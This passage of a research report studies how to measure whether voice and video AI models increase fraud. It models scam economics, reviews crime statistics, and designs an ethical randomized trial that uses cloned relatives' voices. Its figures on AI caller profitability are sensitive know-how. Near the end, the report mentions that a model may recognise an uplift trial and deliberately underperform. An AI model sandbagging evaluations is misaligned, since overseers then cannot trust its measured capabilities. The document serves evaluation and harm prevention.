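For phone fraud, the share reached is the proportion of calls that someone answers, and the share engaging is the proportion of those people who stay to hear the request. Suppose fraudsters make a million calls and 40% of them reach someone. If 10% of those people engage, 5% of those who engage comply, and the average payment is $500, there are 2,000 victims and $1 million in attempted payments. If banks stop 20% of the money, victims lose $800,000.

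The table changes some of these invented figures and keeps engagement at 10% and the average payment at $500:

| Invented case | Calls | Reached | Complying | Attempted payments | Stopped by banks | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 1 million | 40% | 5% | $1 million | 20% | $0.8 million |
| Ten times the calls | 10 million | 40% | 5% | $10 million | 20% | $8 million |
| Ten times the calls, with more call blocking | 10 million | 10% | 5% | $2.5 million | 20% | $2 million |
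| Double the compliance, with stricter banks | 1 million | 40% | 10% | $2 million | 60% | $0.8 million |

The tool that multiplies calls by ten raises losses tenfold, or two and a half times if phone companies respond, but a susceptibility trial would show no uplift from it. The trial would show an uplift of five percentage points from the tool that doubles compliance, even though victims lose no more than before. A developer who relied on the trial alone would restrict the tool that doesn't increase losses instead of the one that does.

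Compliance rates in trials are also far higher than the success rate of an ordinary scam attempt. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, estimates that 6% of adults, or 15.1 million people, lost money to a scam in 2025, and that 41% encountered an attempt at least once a day. At one attempt a day, that 41%, roughly 103 million people, would have received about 38 billion attempts in the year, or about 2,500 for every victim.

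That is a success rate of about 0.04%, compared with the 16.5% of people in the 4,100-person voice survey who said they would or might comply with an AI caller. The two figures are compatible because most real attempts are messages people delete or calls they drop within seconds, whereas the survey's participants had agreed to hear the recording. The survey's figure belongs in the compliance step, and multiplying it by the number of calls dialled would greatly overestimate losses.

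Surveys of victims give a rough idea of the other steps. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) surveyed 3,110 adults. In the past year, 82% had encountered a scam, 43% had interacted with a scammer and 9% had lost money or data, so about a fifth of those who interacted lost something. But these rates are per person over a whole year, and one person may have interacted with many scammers.

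The share of fraudulent payments that banks stop depends heavily on which payments are counted. In 2025, an FBI team that works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers handled $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze 58% of it, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The frozen money equaled only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. In Gallup's survey, 66% of victims recovered nothing.

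The average loss is the hardest to study with volunteers, because no ethical trial takes people's savings. It also depends on a small number of very large thefts. In Gallup's survey, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. A tool that helped fraudsters keep a few wealthy victims paying for months could therefore do more damage than one that persuaded many people to pay once. A trial that ends when a participant first agrees to a request would not measure that damage.

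### Would an AI caller make money?

Heiding and colleagues went a step beyond compliance in the voice survey and estimated what each kind of caller would earn. They put the cost of developing an automated system at $16,120, based on 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. The hourly profits for individual AI systems in this table follow from that cost and their payback periods:

| Caller | Estimated profit per hour | Continuous calling needed to recover development costs |
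|---|---|---|
| Human at US wages | −$27 | – |
| Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI systems | Below zero | Never |
| Sesame | About $1 | 655 days |
| Gemini | About $2.40 | 282 days |
| ElevenLabs | About $3 | 226 days |

The payback periods assume a single line that calls around the clock. With eight hours of calls a day, the shortest would be 678 days. With 100 lines running continuously, it would be just over two days, because the software needs developing only once. The number of simultaneous calls a fraudster can run therefore matters much more than the development cost, if each hour of calling makes a profit.

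It is uncertain whether an AI caller would make a profit, because a small drop in income could erase a margin of $1 to $3. The survey recorded what people said they would or might do, and no one paid anything. Suppose a caller costs $2 an hour to run and would bring in $5 an hour if everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" paid, for a profit of $3. If 60% of them paid, the profit would fall to $1, and if 30% paid, the caller would lose 50 cents an hour.

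Francia and colleagues were more cautious with their email survey, describing participants' choices as "click intention" and not as an estimate of how often real phishing succeeds. Trials could also underestimate losses to real fraud, since fraudsters call back, apply more pressure and occasionally take someone's life savings.

The assumption that human callers earn American wages is a bigger problem. Much of the industry pays less, and some workers are paid nothing. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether AI models will run a marketplace scam, cites a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers have been forced to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. If a human caller also brings in $5 an hour, an American who costs $32 an hour loses the fraudster $27, as in the estimate, but a worker who costs $2 an hour earns the fraudster $3, as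 much as the best AI system.

Coerced labour is the more relevant comparison for organised fraud, though nobody seems to have published a reliable hourly figure for its costs, which include housing, guards and bribes. The estimated loss of $27 an hour is for a business that few criminals would start, so it can't show how much AI would add to the businesses they already run. AI may still help those businesses by supplying fluent speech in more languages or by replacing workers who can escape and testify.

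*I Do Intend to Deliver* points out that a fraudster who automates conversations still pays for the model's output in every one, including those with people who never send money. The scheme makes a profit only if that output is very cheap, most conversations are with people who will pay, or the payments are large enough to cover the cost of the other conversations.

### What crime figures count as AI fraud

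Crime figures measure money people actually lost, but they are a poor guide to the tools used in a fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time it also labelled complaints that involved AI, and it counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million.

According to PPC Land, analysts applied the AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI. Victims who never suspected a synthetic voice would not appear in the AI total, so the label will capture a smaller share of victims as voice clones become more convincing.

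| Source for 2025 | Losses | When a case counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | $20.9 billion | The victim mentions AI unprompted | 2.2% of complaints, 4.3% of losses |
| FTC reports | About $16 billion | No AI figure in its June 2026 summary | – |
| Gallup survey | $68 billion | The victim says yes when asked | 12% of scams |

The gap between 2% and 12% may be due in large part to how victims are asked, though the two groups of victims also differ. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably true of the number of AI-assisted frauds, but it is not certain. In the voice survey, more than half of the people who heard a human scam caller failed to identify the caller as human, so some victims of human callers will blame AI. A complaint may also mention AI because the fraudster was selling shares in an AI trading scheme.

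Most of the labelled losses have little to do with the trials of emergency calls. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, and distress scams with cloned voices for just over $5 million, or 0.6%. The $5 million may understate the harm from cloned voices, because victims could easily miss them, but $893 million is far too high a figure for the cost of voice cloning.

Estimates of total fraud losses are also incomplete or uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in losses, less than a quarter of Gallup's estimate. In Gallup's survey, only 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Victims reported 3% of scams that cost less than $125 and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more, so official figures over-represent expensive frauds. Gallup's total is uncertain because only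 about 300 respondents had lost money themselves, and a few large losses could change it considerably. The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

Some estimates try to correct for under-reporting by multiplying reported losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $148.2 billion in total losses and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Each is about 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figure. The AI estimate therefore appears to assume that victims under-report AI fraud as much as other fraud, although a report counts as AI fraud only if the victim also recognises and mentions the AI.

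### Criminals do use the tools

The evidence that criminals use synthetic voices is stronger than the evidence that the voices earn them more money. In 2026 the security company Mirage Security examined p1bot, a service that charges fraudsters $399 a month for software to impersonate banks in phone calls. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform*, p1bot came with 23 ready-made voices in English, French and Spanish from the company ElevenLabs. The operator still ran the call but could play synthetic messages instead of speaking. After Mirage reported the accounts to ElevenLabs, the company investigated them and took action.

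A criminal who renews a $399 subscription presumably expects to make more than $399 from it, but the gain could come from saving time or hiding an accent rather than from getting a larger share of people to comply. Mirage learned about the service by analysing its code, which could show what the service offered but not how many people criminals had defrauded with it.

The FBI warned in July 2026 that scammers were generating video for live chats with supposed executives and police officers, and for private messages that "prove" an online contact is real. The warning confirms that fraudsters use video in ways that trials have barely studied, but it gives no figures for attempts or losses.

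Voice phishing can also increase without any evidence that AI is responsible. Tech.co's *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a "Significant Surge"* describes a report in which live voice phishing accounted for 11% of the company break-ins investigated in 2025, compared with 6% for email phishing. Some of the groups involved call IT help desks, which a fluent speaker can do without AI.

### Why rising losses do not identify a cause

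To attribute losses to a tool, researchers have to estimate what victims would have lost without it. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a mother in California who heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help and wired $5,400 to Mexico. If an actress crying on a bad line would also have convinced her, the voice clone did not increase her loss, even though it was central to the crime.

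Trends over time have the same problem. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if all the losses labelled as AI-related were new that year and would not have happened without AI, they would account for only a fifth of the increase. The FBI has no AI figure for 2024, so the growth in labelled losses is unknown. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official who linked the rise in the FTC's figures partly to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. AI might have contributed to those large losses, but so might cryptocurrency or better-organised gangs.

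Total losses can be a misleading measure of how persuasive fraudsters' voices are. In South Korea, according to the news outlet fnnews, voice phishing cases fell from 30,982 in 2021 to 18,746 in 2025, while total losses rose by about 27%. The average loss roughly doubled, to 52.6 million won. Experts quoted by fnnews said that criminals had moved from calling the public indiscriminately to selecting vulnerable people with assets. Better selection of targets could explain the whole increase in losses, even if the voices became no more persuasive.

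A comparison group would make crime data far more informative. Suppose a criminal service introduces synthetic voices in some languages but not others. Over the next year, losses to bank-impersonation calls rise by 30% in countries that speak the supported languages and by 20% elsewhere. The difference of ten percentage points estimates the service's effect, provided that losses in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That condition is hard to meet, because the countries also differ in their banks, policing and wealth, and criminals could get voices in the other languages from another supplier. Even so, the comparison would be better evidence than a rise in total losses.

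### How 54% became a general success rate

Trial figures can also be mistaken for crime statistics in public debate. In its summary of the 2025 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft gives a 54% click-through rate for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12% for "standard attempts", and calls this a 4.5-fold increase. These figures appear next to one from Microsoft's own monitoring of 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, so a reader could easily assume that the 54% also came from real attacks.

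Both rates match those for fully AI-written emails and generic spam in the 101-person study by Heiding and colleagues. Each group had only 26 people, so the headline figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates from roughly 1.5 to 14. More importantly, emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate. By leaving that group out, Microsoft made a comparison between targeted and untargeted emails look like a comparison between AI and people.

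News outlets then made the comparison explicit. PC Gamer wrote in its headline that "People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones", although the skilled human writers in the study did just as well as the AI. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* describes AI emails as 4.5 times more likely to fool recipients. On its web page for the report, Microsoft says AI phishing is three times more effective than traditional campaigns, which doesn't match its other figure.

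The articles also repeat the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. That number appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the email study. It is the upper end of an economic estimate based on an experiment that recorded clicks on a harmless link, not payments.

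## How could a new voice or video model be tested on people ethically and informatively?

People respond naturally to a lure only if they have not been warned about it, so the trials that measure fraud best are also the hardest to justify. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe ethics and accuracy as "contradictory forces" in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*. By their standard, an ethical experiment exposes nobody to risk, and participants or their representatives can verify this. In an accurate one, researchers can argue that the success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound for a real attack.

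More can go wrong with a cloned voice than with an email. A father who hears what sounds like his daughter in trouble may be badly frightened, and may hesitate when she really does call for help. The daughter is also a participant because researchers copy her voice to deceive him, so they need her consent as well as his. In the Indiana University trial, researchers used only friends' names without asking, and 30 people complained.

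### What ethics boards allow

In the United States, most universities require an ethics board to approve research on people. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, the board may let researchers withhold information or skip consent altogether if it finds that:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk
- the change to consent does not harm participants' rights or welfare
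- researchers could not practicably do the study without the change
- participants receive the missing information afterwards, whenever possible

William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* adds that the deception must not create risks that participants would have refused had they known everything.

Minimal risk means roughly the risk of everyday life. A fake call from a bank arguably qualifies, since many people get such calls from real fraudsters every week, but a call in a son's voice saying that he has been arrested does not. Researchers could check the William & Mary condition by describing the whole trial to 200 people like the intended participants and asking whether they would take part. If a third said no, the trial would deceive many people against their likely wishes.

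*Designing and conducting phishing experiments* (Finn and Jakobsson, 2007) draws on Jakobsson's experience designing such experiments and Finn's experience reviewing them for an ethics board. In a passage quoted by CAIDA, an internet research centre, Finn and Jakobsson argue that deception does not violate a personal right, because nobody has an absolute right to know the truth. They also question whether researchers should debrief people at all after a naturalistic phishing study.

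The doubt about debriefing is somewhat reasonable for email, because someone who deletes a fake message loses nothing and may first be upset by the debriefing itself. It isn't reasonable when a study clones a relative's voice or likeness. Without a debriefing, a father who was fooled would go on believing that his daughter had asked him for something, she would deny it, and they would have to work out what had happened.

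A company that tests its own model without federal money may not legally need an ethics review. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends one anyway, to help establish that such research is legitimate.

### Should the call come without warning?

The main argument for unannounced tests is that nothing else measures ordinary behaviour. *To Deceive or not to Deceive* points out that people tend to act differently when they know they are being monitored. Volunteers may also be warier or more trusting than other people. A second argument, which Jakobsson makes in ARN's *Phishing researcher targets unsuspecting*, is that unannounced tests improve countermeasures by revealing what works.

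He also describes a scare that came a few months after his team told eBay about an attack it had tested, when criminals began using the same attack on a large scale. They turned out to have been using it already on a smaller scale, so the experiment had not given them the idea. Asking participants for consent would not remove the danger of inspiring criminals, because that danger comes from revealing the method.

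Unannounced tests are harder to justify with voices than with emails. Researchers who phone strangers cannot screen out people whom the call could badly distress, such as a mother whose son died last month. The researchers may also be accused of breaking the law. Angry participants can spoil the data, as when complaints interrupted the 2017 university trial for about 12 hours.

An unannounced trial in which a synthetic voice reads a routine message from a supposed payroll office is defensible as long as an ethics board agrees. Researchers can't defend an unannounced trial that clones the voice of a participant's relative, because the relative has to consent first. It is better to ask both the relative and the participant in advance to accept a deception whose details stay secret. Oregon State University encourages researchers to consider this kind of prospective consent. Having this option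 also makes a complete waiver of consent harder to obtain, since researchers who could ask first can't easily claim that asking is impracticable.

### A protocol for a new cloning model

Suppose a developer wants to know, before release, whether fraudsters could impersonate a relative more successfully with its new model than with the cloning tools they already have. The trial below and its figures are invented.

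Researchers recruit pairs of adult relatives who often talk by phone. One, the speaker, provides a voice to clone, and the other, the target, receives a call. They consent separately so that neither can pressure the other. The speaker agrees to the recording, the cloning and one call to the target, and promises to keep the plan secret. The target agrees to a study of family communication in which researchers will mislead them once within four months. The researchers exclude anyone with dementia, a recent bereavement or a past loss to fraud.

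At enrolment, researchers give each target a six-digit study code and tell them to keep it private. The caller then claims to be a relative and asks for the code, which doesn't give access to anything. No script mentions money, an accident or the police.

In each call, a system plays recorded speech and logs the reply. Every call comes from the same unfamiliar number. A computer picks one of four voices at random only after the target answers, so people who never pick up don't affect the comparison. All four voices say the same words at the same volume and sound quality. Every speaker records the same material, whichever voice their relative will hear, so speakers can't give away the assignment.

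| Voice | People who answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The relative's real voice | 400 | Shows how often people comply with a perfect imitation |
| Clone from an existing tool | 760 | Comparator for the new model |
| Clone from the new model | 760 | The tool under test |
| An unfamiliar person's voice | 400 | Shows how often the story works without a clone |

The unfamiliar voice belongs to a speaker of the same sex and similar age from another pair, who has agreed to this use.

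The main outcome is the share of people who give the correct code before the call ends. Anyone who hangs up, invents a code or offers to ring back counts as refusing. Before explaining the trial, the researchers ask each person whether they believed the caller was their relative. The answers show how much of any effect could have come from belief in the voice.

A researcher listens to each call without knowing which voice is playing, and stops it as soon as the target complies, refuses or sounds upset, or after two minutes at most. An independent monitor pauses the whole trial if more than 1% of targets report distress that lasts beyond the day. A pilot with 200 pairs is too small to rule out a rate above 1%. Even if nobody in it reported lasting distress, the true rate could be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, which would mean about 35 people in the main trial.

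The researcher debriefs the target on the same call, explaining the deception and connecting the real relative, who has agreed to be available. The target can have their data deleted. A week later, whichever voice the target heard, the researchers ask the target and the relative about any distress and their trust in each other. They then delete the recordings and the clones.

### How many pairs and scripts?

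Suppose the existing clone obtains the code from 30% of targets, and the developer decides that a rise to 40% is the smallest that would change its plans. With 80% power and a 0.5% significance threshold, the simple formula gives about 600 people per clone. That figure ignores differences between scripts. If the new model's advantage varies from script to script with a standard deviation of eight points, as in the earlier invented example, the number of scripts matters a great deal:

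| Scripts | People needed per clone |
|---|---|
| 8 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 4,100 |
| 20 | 1,040 |
| 40 | 760 |
| 80 | 670 |

Using forty scripts is sensible, with 19 people hearing each script in each clone. The trial doesn't need to allow separately for differences between speakers, because every target hears a different person's voice.

The groups that hear the real and unfamiliar voices can be smaller because they mainly help interpret the results for the clones. Suppose people comply with the unfamiliar voice 10% of the time, the existing clone 30%, the new clone 40% and the real relative 50%. The existing clone would have closed half of the 40-point gap between a stranger and the real person, and the new one three-quarters of it. The developer could also truthfully say that its model raises compliance ten points above the existing clone, or that it still falls ten points short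 of the real voice, so it should publish all four rates.

If the two clones were equally persuasive, the one-sided test described earlier would give this trial about a 98% chance of ruling out a ten-point uplift. The trial could therefore support a claim of safety as well as one of danger.

In total, 2,320 people have to answer the phone. If 80% do, the researchers need 2,900 pairs, or 5,800 people, and at $50 each the payments would total $290,000. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because the call will surprise people only if it comes weeks or months after they consent, and developers often have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers could recruit pairs and record speakers while the model is still in training, then make all the calls within two or three weeks. Each pair can take part only once, so every major release would need a new panel.

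### What this trial would leave open

Removing fear, money and urgency makes the trial ethically acceptable, but a calm trial may understate how useful existing voice clones are to fraudsters, and perhaps overstate the advantage of a better one. Calling from an unfamiliar number also makes the voice matter more than it would if the screen showed a number the person trusted.

The exclusions that protect people also remove some of the targets fraudsters most want. The remaining participants know that someone will mislead them at some point. Researchers could compare people who consented two weeks before the call with people who consented four months before. If the difference between the clones is much larger in the second group, advance consent is probably distorting the result, though a trial of this size could detect only a very large change.

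A trial that uses recorded speech cannot measure how well a model converses. Like other susceptibility trials, it also does not measure how many calls fraudsters would make or how much victims would lose.

### Changes for live video

Testing live face replacement would require actors who can hold a conversation while the software shows the relative's face. The relative has to consent separately to the use of their face. To isolate the effect of the picture, the same actor should use the same cloned voice in every group, with the camera off in one group, an existing face tool in another and the new tool in the third. The computer should assign each target to a group after they have joined the call, and every group should have the same delay.

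Targets may ask the caller to turn their head or answer a personal question. Actors need fixed rules for responding, or the trial will partly measure the actors' ingenuity. The researcher supervising the call can see the face and will therefore know which group the call belongs to, so an automatic outcome such as the study code is more important. The real relative should join the debriefing on camera.

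The number of actors limits precision, as the number of scripts does. If the new tool's advantage varies by eight points between actors as well as between scripts, a trial with 40 scripts and ten actors could not reach 80% power however many targets it had. With 40 actors, it would need about 1,040 targets for each face tool. A developer would probably do better to start with a cheaper trial of short recorded clips.

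### Guidelines for a different kind of trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomise who has access to AI. A trial of relatives randomises what people hear, so it falls outside that definition, but most of the advice carries over. Some of it needs translating:

| Advice | In a trial that randomises targets |
|---|---|
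| Register the protocol and one main outcome | Applies unchanged |
| Set stopping rules in advance | Applies, with distress added to the measures of data quality |
| Fix the model version | Generate all the audio before the first call |
| Keep everything except the AI identical | Match wording, volume and sound quality |
| Keep participants and assessors unaware of the groups | Easier than usual, because targets don't know that AI is involved |
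| Measure AI literacy beforehand | Ask about age, hearing and how often the pair talk, since questions about AI would give the trial away |
| Tell participants about the AI | Wait until the debriefing, with an ethics board's approval |
| Report harms in every group | Ask about fear and mistrust instead of lost skills |
| Share data and materials | Share outcomes and scripts with qualified researchers, but never the voices |
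| Offer the control group the AI afterwards | Does not fit; offer everyone advice on fraud |

The recommended 0.5% threshold for novel claims is more debatable when the claim is that a product is dangerous, because a strict threshold makes real harm easier to miss. In the invented trial, about 400 people per clone would give an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point rise at the usual 5% threshold, but only a 50% chance at 0.5%. A developer with a small trial could then report no significant uplift, so developers should instead have to rule out an uplift of a stated size.

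The guidelines allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also advise treating p-values as degrees of evidence, not as a pass mark. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research.

### What a developer should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities when a model comes out. Its 28 criteria cover benchmarks in chemistry and biology, not trials on people, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on human uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Developers should report how they chose the task and recruited the sample, what size of effect the study could detect, and how they handled participants who broke the rules. They should also state which models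 and tools participants used and whether safeguards were active.

The appendix recommends disclosing how much AI training participants received. Targets of a voice trial need no training, so the equivalent disclosure is how skilfully the researchers used the model. A team that makes 20 clones of each speaker and picks the best will get a different result from one that uses the first attempt. Reports should therefore state the length of the voice sample, the number of attempts and how the team chose between them. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a company's own employees may be unusually sophisticated and may help each other, so the trial should not be run on staff and their families.

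One of the benchmark criteria, which would be especially useful in fraud trials, is whether developers state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand. In a hypothetical example of good practice, a developer shares its conditions with government institutes in Britain and the United States before testing, and one condition is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. A voice developer could similarly commit to delaying release if its clone beat existing ones by ten points.

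### What practitioners have found difficult

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Nine problems recurred across the interviews, some of which are milder when researchers randomise targets.

Researchers can recruit the targets of fraud directly because they are ordinary people, whereas studies of weapons cannot enlist real terrorists and must use students or professionals as stand-ins. Expectations are also less of a problem. People who know they are using a chatbot may try harder or give up sooner, but a person who answers the phone need not know that the trial involves AI. In a chatbot study, members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot, but a target in a fraud trial cannot secretly obtain a voice or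 video clone of their sister. Targets can still warn other participants, so researchers should avoid recruiting several pairs from one workplace or club.

Interviewees raised other problems. One noticed that a commercial model had started refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. Another pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on others. In fraud, researchers would learn little about fake bank staff from a trial of cloned relatives. A third worried about the "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline rises with each study. Including an unfamiliar human voice in every trial would help with this, because that comparator does not improve from year to year.

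Realism worried several of them. "If it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" asked one, about a cybersecurity study.

Such trials are rare partly for practical reasons. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers broadly agreed that studies of people are valuable, but they lacked time, funding and access to participants. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value such studies less.

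### What developers and regulators do now

Large trials before a model's release are possible when the feared harm is a weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of how much an unreleased model helped with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, compared with internet access. The organisers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams, which played the attackers.

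*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with biology experts, and that outsiders cannot replicate them. It also warns that a model may recognise an uplift trial and underperform. A recorded voice clone can't do this, but a model that conducts live calls might.

No developer of a voice or video model appears to have published a measurement of how much its model helps fraudsters in a 2025 or 2026 system card, or to have cited one when deciding to release a model. The closest published work is the survey of 4,100 people. Half of its authors worked at Meta, but five of the six voice systems it tested came from other companies. Developers may have run private trials. Only one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed worked at an AI company, and three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be published.

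Regulation does not fill the gap. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and that laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists human uplift studies among the possible methods.

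Fraud is not on that list. The code's description of manipulation concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so a scam against one family fits it poorly. A small, specialised voice-cloning model would probably fall outside the safety chapter, even if it could convincingly imitate a relative.
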